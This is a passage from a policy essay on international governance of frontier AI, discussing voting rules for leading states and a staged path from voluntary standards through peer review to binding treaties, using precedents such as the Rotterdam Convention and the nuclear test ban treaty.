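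Under this rule, the other five leading states and nine ordinary members could still adopt a standard that both the United States and China voted against. Founders who wanted to prevent this could require the support of six of the seven leading states. Any two leading states could then block a standard, but neither the United States nor China could do so alone. Requiring all seven would give each a veto, like the permanent members of the Security Council.

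The founders would also have to decide which states count as leading and how often to review the list. Ranking states by investment, computing power or number of frontier developers would produce different lists, and a country that lost its reserved seat might leave the body.

### Staged hardening

Staged hardening lets states start with a voluntary body and move to a treaty later. They first adopt voluntary standards, then review one another's compliance, and finally accept binding duties for a small number of risks. Each stage produces information and working relationships needed for the next.

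Trade in dangerous chemicals is a good precedent for turning a voluntary procedure into a treaty. From 1989 two UN organisations ran a voluntary procedure that let governments decide whether to accept imports of pesticides and other chemicals banned or severely restricted elsewhere. Governments negotiated a treaty on the same procedure, the Rotterdam Convention, between 1996 and 1998, and kept using a voluntary version until the treaty entered into force in 2004. By then, officials had 15 years of experience with the procedure and knew roughly what the treaty would cost them.

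For frontier AI, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | Possible content | Conditions for starting it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Common tests, one form for incident reports, a list of contacts | States agree on basic definitions, and a small permanent staff maintains the texts |
| Peer review | Experts from other countries assess how each government oversees its developers, and publish grades | The standards are precise enough to grade, reviewers have secure access to evidence, and buyers or regulators react to a bad grade |
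| Binding duties | Rules for a few risks, such as biological weapons or the loss of control over a model | The leading states see the same danger, cheating comes to light quickly, and the treaty includes penalties that states will use |

The voluntary stage could begin soon, because it mainly solves coordination problems. Bengio and Altman both asked the Security Council for common incident reporting, and a government can adopt a shared reporting form without revealing how its best models work. This stage could proceed without the United States and China, but governments would then collect few reports from the most important companies.

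Peer review requires more trust because reviewers would see evidence about security and dangerous capabilities, and a careless report could help an attacker. Reviewers could sensibly start with regulators rather than models, as ICAO does with aviation authorities. They could ask whether a country legally requires incident reporting, whether officials enforce that requirement, and whether evaluators can examine a model without the developer's permission. The countries that signed the Call could start reviewing one another now, but few of them host a frontier developer, so the first reports would do more to test the review method than to scrutinize the companies.

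Binding duties should be few, because each extra subject they cover gives another government a reason to refuse. In a September 2025 press release, the campaign Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers want a list of prohibitions, checks that auditors can carry out and an independent body to oversee them, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. They left governments to decide what to prohibit. As of early December 2026, governments had no such agreement.

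Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be easier to adopt than to enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. A new ban would therefore add little unless it also required governments to control which models can give dangerous help to private users, and to let others check that they do.

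The rule for entry into force can also stop a treaty at the last stage. Governments adopted a ban on all nuclear test explosions in 1996, but it takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The treaty's monitoring network works anyway and detected all of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. For AI, this suggests building the means of verification without waiting for the last ratification, and requiring ratification only from states whose absence would make the duty pointless.

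### The risk of stopping at the first stage

Many voluntary standards never become anything stricter. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments could not agree on a treaty to protect forests and adopted non-binding principles instead. They adopted another non-binding text in 2007, and there is still no global forest treaty.

A voluntary stage can make later stages less likely. Ministers can cite the standard as proof that they have acted, and companies can use it in their advertising. Public attention fades, and companies that have adapted to weak rules gain a reason to defend them. But the realistic alternative to a weak forest text may have been no text, and a failed attempt at a treaty can use up years of goodwill. For AI, the American position in late 2026 makes a treaty with strong powers very unlikely for now, so holding out for one would probably leave governments with nothing.

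A more serious objection is that this process could take too long. The chemicals procedure took 15 years to become binding. At the same pace, a voluntary AI standard from 2027 would become binding in 2042. Governments could shorten this by working on several stages at once, for example by drafting a narrow treaty while reviewers test their methods. They could also schedule the next step in the original standard. If it required a vote on peer review after 18 months, a government that wanted to stop would have to say so publicly.

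The Call's idea of convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold could serve the same purpose. Members would have to choose the tests in advance, require developers to report the results within days and let a minority, say a third of the members, call the meeting. If a simple majority had to agree, states that preferred to do nothing could keep the subject off the agenda. Governments at the meeting would have to respond to the same evidence at the same time, though none would be obliged to accept a limit.
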